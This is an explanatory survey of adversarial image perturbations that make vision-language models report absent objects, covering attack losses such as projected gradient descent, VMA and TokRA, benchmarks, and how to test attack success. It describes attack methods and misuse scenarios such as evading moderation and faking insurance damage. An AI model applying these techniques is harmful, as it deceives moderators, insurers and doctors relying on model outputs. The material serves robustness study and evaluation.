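# Adversarially induced object hallucination in multimodal language models

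## What induced hallucination is and why models are prone to it

A vision-language model is a language model that also takes images as input. It can describe a photograph or answer questions about it, but it sometimes describes things that the photograph does not contain. Researchers call this error hallucination. It is induced hallucination if someone altered the image to cause the error, and ordinary hallucination if nobody tampered with the image.

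Several vision-language models correctly answer no when asked whether a photograph of a banana on a plate contains a knife. *GHOST* (Yazdan Parast, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) altered the photograph slightly so that the banana's stem looks a little like the edge of a blade, and the same models then answered yes. A person can see this edit but would not mistake the stem for a knife. Many other attacks leave the scene as it is and change the pixel values by amounts too small to notice.

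### From the picture to the answer

In the usual design, an image encoder divides the picture into patches and turns them into vectors. Most encoders derive from CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions. A projector, often just a small neural network, then maps these vectors into the space in which the language model represents words. The resulting vectors are called visual tokens, and most of them correspond to a particular region of the image. The language model writes its answer one token at a time, conditioning each on the visual tokens, the question and what it has already written. The visual tokens are its only access to the picture. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes some newer models that have no separate encoder and map patches almost directly to tokens.

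A false object can enter at any step. The encoder may produce features that match a knife better than a banana stem. The projector may map accurate features close to the wrong words. The language model may also mention a knife because knives often appear with plates, regardless of what the visual tokens encode.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, separately tested the components of LLaVA, a widely studied open model. When given a written list of the objects instead of the image, LLaVA's 7-billion-parameter language model answered at least 99.67% of yes/no questions about object presence correctly, compared with 85% to 87% when given the image. The list makes the test easy, because the model only has to find a word in it. On questions about relations between objects, the same model did slightly worse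 with text (63.2%) than with the image (67.6%). CLIP, tested alone on matching images to sentences that named a present or an absent object, was right 83% to 87% of the time, so some of the errors arise before the language model runs.

The projector is harder to judge. It loses little information. A simple classifier scored 71.97% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition dataset, using the features before projection and 70.83% using those after it. But the projected features had almost no similarity to the embeddings of the matching captions (cosines of 0.03 to 0.06), which Jing and colleagues consider a possible cause of hallucination. The model still answers most questions correctly, so low similarity alone can't be disabling. Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, describe a different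 fault at this step. They link hallucination to visual tokens that match a few vocabulary words very sharply, which they interpret as overconfidence in irrelevant visual features.

### Kinds of false report

Studies sort hallucinations by what the model gets wrong:

- **Object hallucination** is a report of a thing that is not in the picture, such as the knife.
- **Attribute hallucination** gives a real object a property it lacks. A test question might be whether the dog is red.
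- **Relation hallucination** misstates how objects stand to one another, for instance by putting the dog on the table when it is beside it.
- **Text hallucination** is a report of words or numbers that the picture does not carry, such as an invented licence plate or expiry date.

In each case the model asserts that something absent is present, which is an insertion error. Denying or leaving out something that is present is an omission error. Some papers count both as hallucination, and an attack can increase one type of error without increasing the other.

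### Why models hallucinate without an attacker

In the much-cited paper *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023) studied image descriptions written by MiniGPT-4, an open model from the same year. They linked hallucination to objects that often occur together, objects the model wrote with low probability, and late position in the description. They used 5,000 images from COCO, a collection of labelled everyday photographs, to study co-occurrence, and 200 for each of the other two factors. They then built a correction method, LURE, based on these findings.

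Their own evidence on co-occurrence is weaker than it looks. For each pair of objects, they divide the number of descriptions that mention both by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second, then add up the results over the hallucinated objects in a caption. Taken literally, this gives a caption without hallucinated objects a score of zero, so hallucinated captions naturally score higher. They also offer a theorem for a simplified model, but the error given by the formula in its proof falls as co-occurrence rises, when it should rise for the proof to work.

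Better evidence comes from POPE, a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether an object is present in a picture. *Beyond Language Priors* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives POPE scores from which the rate of false yes answers can be calculated. LLaVA-1.5 wrongly answered yes for about 14% of absent objects chosen at random, and for about 35% of absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. For the newer Qwen2.5-VL, the rates were about 1% and 5%, so the pattern persists at a much lower level.

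Co-occurrence contributes to a model's language prior, which is what the model would predict from text and training statistics without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested what this prior alone produces by asking frontier models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions common in benchmark testing, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included licence plates and expiry dates. Because there were no images to contradict the models, the experiment did not test whether a prior can override visual evidence.

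*When Words Speak Louder than Images* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a model can recognize what is in an image and still give a wrong answer suggested by the text. In one example, women play soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and a model has to complete a sentence about what the women are playing. It may choose volleyball, the likelier word in a sentence about women on a beach. The study collected cases in which a model guessed wrongly from the sentence alone and kept its guess after receiving the image. In these cases, the four models tested still confirmed that the true object or activity was in the picture 64% to 93% of the time. They rejected the false alternative (are the women playing volleyball?) only 16% to 30% of the time, compared with 53% to 61% in cases where the image had corrected the guess. A bias towards answering yes could explain part of the gap between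 confirming and rejecting, since yes was the right answer only when confirming, but it would not explain why the two groups of cases differ so much. An attacker who wants a model to report an absent object may therefore not have to hide anything that is in the image.

The link between hallucination and uncertainty is less well supported. Zhou and colleagues measured each object's uncertainty as −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the word when it wrote it, and found that most hallucinated objects had high uncertainty. Earlier, *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation* (2021) reported only weak correlations in four image-captioning models. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (2026) tested two common measures, entropy and confidence, as predictors of hallucination on 50 COCO images. The measures scored 0.380 and 0.401,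 where 0.5 is chance. These results come from small samples, but together with the confident descriptions of missing images, they are reason enough not to treat a model's confidence as a sign that an object is there. Uncertainty inside the encoder may be more informative. Seo, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *On Epistemic Uncertainty of Visual Tokens for Object Hallucinations*, report that uncertain visual tokens correlate with hallucinated objects.

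Hallucinations do tend to appear late in an answer, but length is probably not the cause. Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) reproduced the pattern with 500 COCO images in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. When they cropped the picture to about a third of its area, or put two sentences of description into the prompt and asked for other details, hallucinations came earlier. Their explanation is that a model that has run out of things it recognises keeps going to make the answer complete, and fills in what would fit. The same hallucinated objects also tend to recur. Across five different prompts for the same image, only about 30% of them appeared in just one answer. Long answers are also vulnerable to attention sinks, which are generated tokens, often punctuation, that draw most of the attention of later tokens.

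The explanations so far attribute much of the hallucination to language. Xu and colleagues counter that short yes/no answers depend more on the image, and that errors in them often come from the visual features. They varied the quality of the visual information LLaVA-1.5 receives and measured its average accuracy on POPE. Noise in the image lowered accuracy from 0.842 to 0.739, a weaker encoder lowered it to 0.822, and a stronger encoder raised it to 0.864. The noise result could also reflect language priors, since *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) reports a similar decline and links it to the model relying more on expectation when the image shows less. The encoder results are more persuasive because the image stays the same.

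*SHIELD* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similarly ambiguous result. When given pure random noise, LLaVA-1.5 often reported cars, chairs and tables. The paper attributes this to an encoder that produces features of common objects whatever the input, but a language model that guesses common objects when the features are uninformative would behave in the same way. Both explanations could be true, and an attacker could exploit either by distorting the features until they indicate the false object or by weakening them until the language model relies on its prior.

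### Adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image that someone has computed in order to change a model's output. The attacker chooses a target t, such as the answer "yes" to a question about a knife, and a loss L that is small when the model's output or internal state is close to that target. With x for the original image and δ for the change, the problem is:

minimise L(x + δ, t), with no entry of δ larger than ε in either direction and x + δ still a valid image.

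The number ε is the perturbation budget. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the budget is written as a fraction of 255. A budget of 4/255 lets each value move by at most four levels, or 1.6% of the intensity range, so 120 can become anything from 116 to 124. At 16/255 the limit is 6.3%. The budget limits only the change to each value, so an attack may alter every pixel.

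Projected gradient descent is a standard way to search for δ. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would bring the output closer to the target, and changes every value slightly in that direction. The attacker then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value, a step called projection, and repeats the process. In symbols, x becomes Π(x − α · sign(∇L)), where α is the step size and Π is the projection. Xu and colleagues print a plus sign instead of the minus, which would increase the loss they set out to minimise.

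Xu and colleagues turned correct yes/no answers into hallucinated ones with 100 such steps and a budget of 16/255. They conclude that the features of many objects lie close to the decision boundary between a yes and a no, even in clean images. This closeness is relative, because much smaller budgets required far more steps and much larger ones made the noise visible.

Computing these gradients requires white-box access, which means access to the model's weights. An attacker with black-box access can only send images and read the answers. Attackers usually get round this limit by transfer, which means optimising the image on an open model and then using it on the closed one. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) points out that an open encoder is enough, because an image made against it can be used on any system built on the same encoder. Transfer usually requires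 a larger change to the image. *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, 2026) reports that most transfer attacks of this kind use budgets of 8/255 to 16/255, whereas its own white-box attack could replace one object with another at 4/255.

### Three events under one name

Papers often use "hallucination" for three different things that testers need to distinguish. Ordinary hallucination happens without an attacker. An untargeted attack makes a model err more often but doesn't control which errors it makes. A targeted attack makes it report a specific falsehood that the attacker chose, such as the knife.

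The experiments show how easily invented objects and missed ones can be confused. Huang and colleagues found that a few steps of attack sharply lowered LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE, which they describe as more hallucination. But F1 falls both when a model invents objects and when it misses real ones, so some of the damage may be omission errors. Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing attack, PA-Attack, to target a chosen object and tried it on Qwen3-VL. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the rate at which the model denied the object really in the picture rose from 7.5% to 31%, but it named the attacker's object in only about 0.5% of cases. An accuracy score alone would not have shown that the model denied the real object far more often than it named the chosen one.

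Anyone whose pictures reach a model can supply an altered one. A user could get a moderation model to describe a banned image as harmless, a claimant could get an insurer's model to report damage that never happened and so win a payout, and someone who tampers with a medical scan before a model interprets it could lead a doctor to follow up a finding that is not there. Zhang and colleagues add that a targeted attack yields a coherent description, which gives a human auditor little sign that anything is wrong. However, their perturbations did not have to survive compression or rescaling, which many services apply to the images they receive.

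## Measuring whether an attack caused a false report

A hallucination benchmark can show that a model reported something absent from an image, but not, on its own, that tampering caused the false report, because the common benchmarks were designed for untampered images. A tester therefore needs controls as well as a measure of false reports.

### Yes/no questions

The simplest test is to ask whether the object is there. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, built POPE this way from 500 COCO photographs. Each photograph comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. POPE has three versions, which differ only in how they select the absent objects:

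- The random version draws them from all COCO objects missing from the photograph.
- The popular version uses the missing objects that are most frequent in the whole dataset.
- The "adversarial" version uses the missing objects that most often appear alongside those in the photograph.

The adversarial version uses the same unaltered photographs and only makes the questions harder, so it involves no attack despite its name. A good score on it is no evidence that a model withstands altered images.

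Accuracy is the share of correct answers, and the yes-ratio is the share of questions to which the model said yes. Precision is the share of yes answers that were correct, and recall is the share of present objects to which the model said yes. POPE's main score, F1, combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Insertion errors lower precision and omission errors lower recall, so two models with nearly the same F1 can make different errors. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) tested 17 open models, and two of the best were InternVL2.5-26B, with an F1 of 90.1%, and Ovis2-8B, with 90.0%. InternVL2.5-26B answered yes for 14.4% of absent objects and no for 6.5% of present ones, while Ovis2-8B answered yes for 5.1% of absent objects and no for 14.0% of present ones. The number to report for insertion errors is the false-yes rate, the share of absent objects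 for which the model answered yes. If a paper leaves it out, a reader can calculate it as twice the yes-ratio minus recall for any test that, like POPE, has equal numbers of present and absent objects.

Some apparent errors come from POPE's labels. Two people relabelled the images for *RePOPE* and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% were ambiguous. For "no" labels, the figures were 1.7% and 4.3%. A wrong "no" label makes a correct answer count as a hallucination, as when the original annotators missed a person behind glass. If they wrongly labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, a model that reports a motorcycle is marked correct. On POPE's random version, correcting the labels almost doubled the number of false "yes" answers counted for most models. Correcting labels can also reduce the error count. *SpecLook* (2026) rescored 234 supposedly wrong answers with the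 new labels and found that 137 were right, 41 concerned ambiguous objects and 56 were still wrong.

Graders usually search the reply for the word "yes" or "no". Li and colleagues warn that models sometimes use neither. An altered image could make such replies more common, so testers should count them separately instead of treating them as a "no".

### Free descriptions

To test whether a model will mention a false object unprompted, the tester has to ask for a description, because a direct question already names the object. The two tests mostly agree on untampered images. MiniGPT-4 answered yes when asked about 961 of the 1,034 objects it had mentioned in its captions. The tests could disagree if an attacker optimises an image for only one kind of answer.

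The standard score for descriptions is CHAIR, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined in two forms:

CHAIR_I = hallucinated objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_S = captions with at least one hallucinated object / all captions

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives an example in which a model described a woman talking on a phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects in the caption is missing from the image, so CHAIR_I is 1/3, and CHAIR_S counts the whole caption as hallucinated.

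Rohrbach and colleagues determine which objects are in a picture by combining COCO's object labels with the captions people wrote for that picture. They use a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to COCO's 80 object classes, and they ignore every object outside those classes. Their metric, CHAIR, therefore would not rise if an attack made a model report a syringe, which is not one of the 80. It also doesn't cover attributes, relations or text.

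CHAIR also depends heavily on how much the model writes. Li and colleagues changed their request from a "short caption" to a "brief description", which nearly tripled the average length of mPLUG-Owl's captions and raised its CHAIR_S from 25.4% to 76.8%. Testers now often ask for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, as *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) does, which is long enough for many hallucinations to appear late in the text. An attack could raise the score just by making a model write more. The tester should therefore keep the prompt and token limit fixed, and report caption length with and without the attack.

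A model can also get a good CHAIR score by saying very little. In *AMBER*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) therefore add a score called Cover, the share of annotated objects that the description mentions. They annotated 1,004 images, mostly ones that models were unlikely to have trained on, and included background items such as the floor. A third score, Hal, is the share of descriptions with at least one hallucination. GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than the open model Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%) but a higher Hal (30.7% against 23.6%). It also covered far more of each scene (67.1% against 49.4%), which gave it more chances to make a mistake. A fourth score, Cog, is the share of mentioned objects that are on a list of absent things the annotators expected a model to hallucinate. It may be the most informative score for attacks that exploit the language prior.

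AMBER also has yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations (whether two objects touch). It calculates precision and recall for "no" answers, so an insertion error lowers recall in AMBER but precision in POPE. LLaVA-1.5's recall was 71.5% for objects and 51.0% for attributes, meaning it failed to reject 28.5% of the absent objects and almost half of the false attributes. The object questions all concern absent things, so they can reveal insertion errors but not omissions, and a model that always answered "no" would get them all right.

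Researchers often use a language model as a judge to find errors outside any fixed list. *Mirage in the Eyes* (2025), whose attack works by inducing attention sinks, gave GPT-4 human-written annotations of each picture and had it check the model's description sentence by sentence. It reported the shares of sentences and words that were hallucinated, and the word share reached 75.74%. Comparing such a figure with another paper's requires knowing whether it counts every word of a sentence that contains one false object.

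Judges make mistakes too. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) checked their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, against labels from Claude Opus 4.7, though they call this a calibration against a human labeller. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.77 for whether an answer contained the attacker's content. The two models mostly agree, but they could be making the same mistakes. It is also safer to give a judge annotations or the original picture, because the altered one might mislead the judge as well.

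An object detector can replace part of the judge's work. Guesmi and Shafique (2026), in *Do Not Leave a Gap*, studied attacks that hide an object, which often lead the model to invent another one. In one case, an attack removed a person from the description of a park, and the model added a fire hydrant. To measure this, they list the objects in the captions of the original and the altered image, take those that appear only in the second caption, and have a detector called GLIP look for each in the altered image. An object counts as hallucinated if GLIP can't locate it with a confidence above 0.3:

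grounded hallucination rate = new objects the detector cannot find / all objects in the altered image's caption

This method works for any object the detector can search for, and the detector check means that a real object the model left out of its original caption doesn't count as an error. But the detector, GLIP, could miss a small object, or the perturbation could fool it too. The published values also need checking, because in 23 of the 24 attack results in the main table, the rate is exactly one minus the share of original objects that remain in the new caption, though the definitions don't require this.

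### Which way the error goes

The choice of question determines which hallucinations a test can detect. *Attention! You Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack called VMA on 518 images from POPE, asking about an object present in each image and counting a denial as a hallucination. It reports that, with a budget of only 4/255, the attack caused hallucination in at least 98.97% of cases on each of four open models, compared with 0.34% to 6.69% on the unaltered images. This is strong evidence that an attacker can make these models deny visible objects, such as a clock or a train. However, the test measures only omission errors, not how often the models report objects that are absent.

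Some denials also included an invented object. Phi3 responded to an altered picture of an airplane by saying that there was no airplane and that the image showed a drone. The invented drone did not affect the success rate. In a separate experiment, VMA made the same models produce sentences chosen in advance about 90% of the time, so it can probably cause insertion errors too, but the hallucination success rate does not measure them.

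A change in the answer is even weaker evidence. Liu and Lao compared 6,615 pairs of answers, each pair from the same model and question with an original and an altered picture. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the text changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, but only 50 pairs (0.756%) contained anything related to what the attacker wanted, and two contained the exact phrase. BLIP-2, one of the four models, never changed its answer, and the 50 pairs make up 1.1% of the total without it. The text comparison also overstates how much the answers changed. It counted all of Qwen2-VL's answers as changed, while the judge found a substantial change in 56.2%.

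These low rates come from one attack, which passes the attacker's signal through a second network that seems to erase much of its content. Attacks aimed directly at one model can succeed far more often. Testers should separately count answers that changed, became false, reported an absent object, or reported the object the attacker chose. A paper that gives a single success rate should state which of these it measures.

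### Controls

The original image is the basic control. The tester asks the same model the same question about the original and attacked images, using the same settings. If the model reports a nonexistent knife in the original, the attack didn't cause the error.

The next control is random noise with the same budget. Noise alone can make a model less accurate, as it did for LLaVA-1.5 in Xu and colleagues' experiments, so part of an attack's effect may come from general image degradation. Attack perturbations often push many pixel values to the limit, so noise that randomly adds or subtracts the full ε is a fairer comparison than noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε, which is weaker on average. *Mirage in the Eyes* includes a noise control. The VMA hallucination results do not, although noise of 4/255 would hardly explain a jump from below 7% to 99%.

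Someone also has to confirm that the object is still absent from the altered image. With a tiny perturbation, this mostly means catching label errors like those in POPE. A visible edit, such as the reshaped banana stem in GHOST, might in effect draw the object, which would make the model's "yes" correct. The procedure from *RePOPE* suits both cases. Two people look at the picture, agree on a label and drop the question if the answer is debatable. They should see the altered image without knowing the model's answer.

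An attack may also work for only one phrasing. The tester should ask in several ways, including some that the attacker did not optimise for, and add an open request for a description. Liu and Lao used 15 questions per image, covering ordinary users, AI agents and requests to read a screenshot. The success criterion for TokRA, an attack that inserts chosen content, consists of four questions. It is just as important to ask about other absent objects. If the model now answers yes when asked about a knife, a giraffe and a surfboard, the attack has made it answer yes whatever the object, which is a different fault from falsely reporting a knife.

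The evidence that wording matters little for POPE is weak. Li and colleagues tried four phrasings on LLaVA and got F1 scores between 66.67% and 68.65%, which they took as a sign of stability. But a model that always answers yes gets an F1 score of 66.67% on a balanced test under any phrasing, and LLaVA answered yes about 95% of the time with the first phrasing, so the scores had almost no room to vary.

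The answer should also stay fluent. If the perturbation produces broken text that happens to contain "knife", a user would notice and an automatic filter could catch it. *Mirage in the Eyes* has GPT-4 rate grammar, fluency and naturalness from 0 to 9, separately from hallucination. It also reports that the attacked answers were about as long as normal ones, so longer answers don't explain the additional errors.

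### How many questions are enough

Suppose a model answers 300 POPE questions with 86% accuracy. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of such a score as √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. For this model, the standard error is √(0.86 × 0.14/300), or 2.0 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, about 3.9 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 90%.

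This formula assumes that the questions are independent, but POPE's 300 questions come from only 50 images, and a dark or cluttered image tends to cause several wrong answers at once. If any two answers about the same image have a correlation of r, asking six questions per image multiplies the variance by 1 + 5r. With r = 0.2, the variance doubles and the interval grows to about ±5.6 points. If all six answers were always right or wrong together, the test would have only 50 independent results and the interval would be ±9.6 points. Miller found that accounting for such groups more than tripled the standard error on one reading test, but that test has about 16 questions per passage. With six questions per image, the standard error can grow by a factor of at most √6, or about 2.4.

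The practical remedy is to resample whole images when estimating the interval. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, treats grouped questions this way. Pooling POPE's three versions doesn't solve the problem, because they share the same images and "yes" questions. This kind of overconfidence seems common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical language model evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

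An attack test needs only the change in accuracy, which a paired comparison measures much more precisely. Suppose accuracy falls from 86% on the original images to 81% on the altered ones. If the tester treats the two scores as separate samples, the difference is 5 points with an interval of ±5.9, which includes zero. If the tester instead compares the answers question by question and finds that 21 went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, the other 273 contribute no difference and the interval shrinks to ±3.4. The drop is then distinguishable from chance, at least before allowing for shared images, for which Miller also gives a paired formula. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that controlled paired experiments can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can.

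The 27 changed answers still include changes in both directions. To measure insertion, the tester should use only the questions about absent objects, which halves the sample to 150, and compare the false-yes rate under the attack with the rate under random noise. If the model's token probabilities are available, the probability of "yes" can reveal shifts too small to change the answer. If only sampled answers are available, asking each question several times and averaging reduces the variation from sampling. Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature (which controls how random the answers are) for this purpose, because it changes the model's behaviour and can even increase the error.

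If a model already says yes to nearly every question, a larger sample won't help to measure an attack's effect. In the original POPE results, mPLUG-Owl answered yes to 96.23% of the questions in the random version and was right 53.30% of the time. These figures and its recall imply that it said yes to about 1,394 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects. A perfect attack could therefore add only 106 false yes answers and lower accuracy by 3.5 points. In a 300-question sample, it could flip only about 11 answers, which could be mistaken for noise. MultiModal-GPT said yes to every question in the popular and adversarial versions, so an attack could not add any false yes answers. A small measured effect on such a model is not evidence that it resists attack. A tester should first check the false-yes rate on the original images, and choose a model or a set of questions for which it is low.

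## Perturbations that insert a chosen object, attribute or text

To make a model report a specific object, attribute or text that isn't in the image, an attacker optimizes the perturbation using a loss that targets it. One common loss favors outputs that give the attacker's chosen answer. Another moves the model's representation of the image towards that of a different image or a phrase. Both can succeed with changes too small to notice, but they tend to fail in different ways.

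### Two loss functions

The first approach raises the probability of a chosen answer. Suppose the attacker wants the tokens y₁ to y_K in reply to a question q. The loss is the average negative log-probability of those tokens:

L = −(1/K) Σ log P(y_k | y₁ … y_{k−1}, x + δ, q)

At each position, the attacker gives the model the earlier tokens of the chosen answer (teacher forcing), so one forward pass gives the probabilities of all K answer tokens. The attacker needs white-box access to both the language model and the encoder because the gradient is backpropagated through both.

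A sentence is harder to control than a classifier's label because each token's probability distribution depends on the tokens before it. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (2025), which introduced VMA, reports that ordinary projected gradient descent failed to control LLaVA's output precisely on random pairs of images and prompts. VMA instead optimises a separate variable that a fixed function converts into an image within the perturbation budget. Even a model that produces the chosen words may contradict them when asked something else. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that made LLaVA output a fixed string 94% of the time with a budget of 4/255, although the same budget did not make it consistently assert a false fact.

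The second approach leaves the answer out of the loss. If f is the image encoder and t is a target picture, the attacker minimises

L = −cos(f(x + δ), f(t))

where the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. If the target is a phrase, the matching text encoder supplies the second vector. No question appears in this loss, so the same altered image can mislead a model whatever the user asks, and the attacker needs only the encoder's gradients.

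An early version was AttackVLM, from *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023). One form of the attack matched the image to the target text. The other used an image generator to turn the text into a picture and matched the image to that picture, which worked better. *ADVEDM* (2025) suggests this is because encoders such as CLIP place images and texts in somewhat separate parts of their shared space, so the features of a phrase are a poor guide to the features of a matching image.

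*Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) applied the idea to encoders that put several kinds of input in one space, including ImageBind and Amazon's proprietary Titan. The attack misled image classification, audio retrieval and the generation of text and images, and the attacker did not need to know how the encoder's output would be used. *Breaking the Illusion* (2025) gives the example of an attacker aligning a photograph with the phrase "a man in a prison cell".

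### Replacing the picture token by token

Most attacks of this second kind match a single vector that summarises the whole image. TokRA, the attack by Zhang and colleagues, matches every visual token to the token at the same position in a target image. They first resize the target to the dimensions of the source, so that each token covers the same region in both. The loss is

L = −(1/|S|) Σ_s (1/N) Σ_i cos(f_{s,i}(x + δ), f_{s,i}(x_target))

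Here i runs over the N token positions, and s runs over the four sets of tokens that Qwen3-VL, the main model tested, uses to pass the picture to its language model. One set enters at the input, and a component called DeepStack adds the other three to early layers.

The test used 469 pairs of COCO images with different main subjects, such as a dog and a cat. The pairs ranged from closely related categories to distant ones, because an attack may be harder when the categories differ more in meaning. For each altered image, Zhang and colleagues separately asked the model to name the main object, describe the image in one sentence, say whether the target was present, and say whether the source object was present. They counted a complete replacement only if the model named the target, confirmed it was present and denied that the source was. The content of the description did not count, but all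 four answers had to be proper language.

| Model and input | Budget | Confirms the target | Complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, images | 2/255 | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-VL, images | 4/255 | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3-VL, images | 8/255 | 98.3% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, images | 2/255 | 38.8% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, images | 4/255 | 79.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, images | 8/255 | 96.4% | 66.1% |
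| Qwen3-VL, video | 1/255 | 70.3% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, video | 2/255 | 90.6% | 63.3% |

At 4/255, asking only "Is there a cat in this image?" gives a success rate more than twice as high as also asking about the dog. Both rates are valid, but they suit different concerns. A false yes is enough for a claimant inventing damage to a car, since the model can still recognize the car. To pass off a banned image as harmless, an attacker also needs the model to fail to report the original content.

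The paper doesn't report answers for the unaltered images. The images in each pair are only known to differ in their main subject, so some source images may already contain the target in the background. This probably matters little, because a much weaker attack in the same study got a yes for the target in about 8% of pairs at 1/255, which is a rough upper limit on how many would have been yes without an attack. One language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and nobody checked its judgements against a person's, though short answers such as "yes" and "cat" are hard to misjudge.

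It is less clear why TokRA works. When Zhang and colleagues aligned only the three DeepStack sets, the rate of complete replacement at 4/255 rose from 38.2% to 50.1%. When they aligned only the main set, it fell to 12.6%. At this small perturbation limit, aligning only the DeepStack sets is therefore more effective than matching everything the language model receives. The results cover only two models from one family. On LLaVA-1.5, the optimisation did not converge within the 500 steps allowed.

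The video results come from 128 pairs of five-second clips. On still images, a budget of 1/255 produced almost no complete replacements. The number of visual tokens does not on its own explain the difference between video and still images, because the rate of complete replacement at 2/255 varied by less than 8 points across sampling rates of 0.5 to 4 frames per second. The clips and photographs come from different datasets, which could explain some of the difference. The video attack requires the model to sample exactly the frames that the attacker altered and to receive them without re-encoding.

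### Inserting one thing does not remove another

Zhang and colleagues compared TokRA with an answer-likelihood attack, which optimized the image so that the model would answer "What is the main object in this image?" with the target's name. This attack did better than TokRA on that question and about as well at getting the model to say yes when asked about the target. But the model often still confirmed the source object, which the attack's loss did not include, and complete replacement levelled off at about 24% for perturbation budgets from 4/255 to 16/255.

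This plateau may be partly due to the optimisation stopping as soon as every token of the target's name was the model's top prediction, which would often have left a larger budget unused. Zhang and colleagues stopped early because further optimisation damaged the model's language. An attacker could instead add other questions to the loss, including one that rewards denying the dog, but the experiment does not show how well that would work.

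On video, the answer-likelihood attack did worse when the model saw more frames. At 2/255, the share of clips in which the model denied the source fell from 51.6% at 0.5 frames per second to 20.3% at 4 frames per second. Each extra frame may add evidence that the attack has to override.

PA-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues adapted for chosen targets, failed in the opposite way. On images, it sometimes removed the source object from the model's answers but almost never inserted the target. The gap was wider on video, where at 16/255 the model denied the source in 74.2% of clips and named the target in 3.9%. In the main text, Zhang and colleagues attribute PA-Attack's weakness to a global objective that does not match positions, but their appendix shows that the adapted version does match them. The adapted version differs from TokRA in aligning only one set of features, giving some tokens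 more weight than others, and taking steps of 4/255, so that a single step can use up a 4/255 budget. TokRA itself managed only 12.6% when restricted to the main set of tokens, so the missing sets probably explain much of PA-Attack's failure. The comparison is good evidence that a model can lose the source without gaining the target, but weaker evidence about which attack design is best.

*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* found the same asymmetry in four other open models. Its attack uses only the encoder and minimises the mean squared difference between the features of the altered image and those of the target. On 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255), the untargeted attack changed the meaning of the description at least 93% of the time on every model. The targeted attack produced the target's description for 41% of pairs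 on Granite-Vision, 26% on FastVLM, 9% on Qwen2.5-VL and 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. Quadrupling the budget raised the targeted success rate to 25% on Qwen2.5-VL but left it at 2% on Phi-3.5-Vision. The paper calls Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust on the basis of these targeted results, although the untargeted attack changed the meaning of its descriptions 93% of the time.

TokRA reached 66% on a larger Qwen2.5-VL with a smaller budget, compared with 9% here. The two studies used different success criteria, and TokRA ran for 500 steps instead of 50. The gap is also a reason to be cautious about low success rates, which can simply mean that the attack was weak.

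### Semantic fusion

When an attack inserts the target without fully removing the source, the model tends to describe one coherent scene that contains both, and it seldom describes the result as strange. Zhang and colleagues call this semantic fusion. In one example, they altered a picture of a dog on sunlit stone steps towards a picture of a tabby cat, and Qwen3-VL described the cat lying on the steps from the dog picture. That case met all the criteria for complete replacement, so fusion also occurs in attacks that count as full successes.

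In another example, they altered a film clip towards a video of someone peeling a potato. The model described a person peeling a cylindrical object with a knife, but its description still included the woman, the outdoor setting and the watermark from the film. When asked for the main object, it answered "banana", although neither video contained a banana.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the coherence to the language model, which they think reconciles conflicting visual signals. The altered tokens might instead encode a mixture that the language model simply describes. Zhang and colleagues did not count how often fusion happens. Partial replacement, in which the model confirms the target but fails to name it or to deny the source, occurred in 42.4% of image pairs at 4/255, but that figure comes from short answers about single objects and does not measure how often descriptions blend the two.

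A score based only on target words can mislead when there is fusion, because the description can contain every expected word about the cat and still mostly describe the dog's surroundings.

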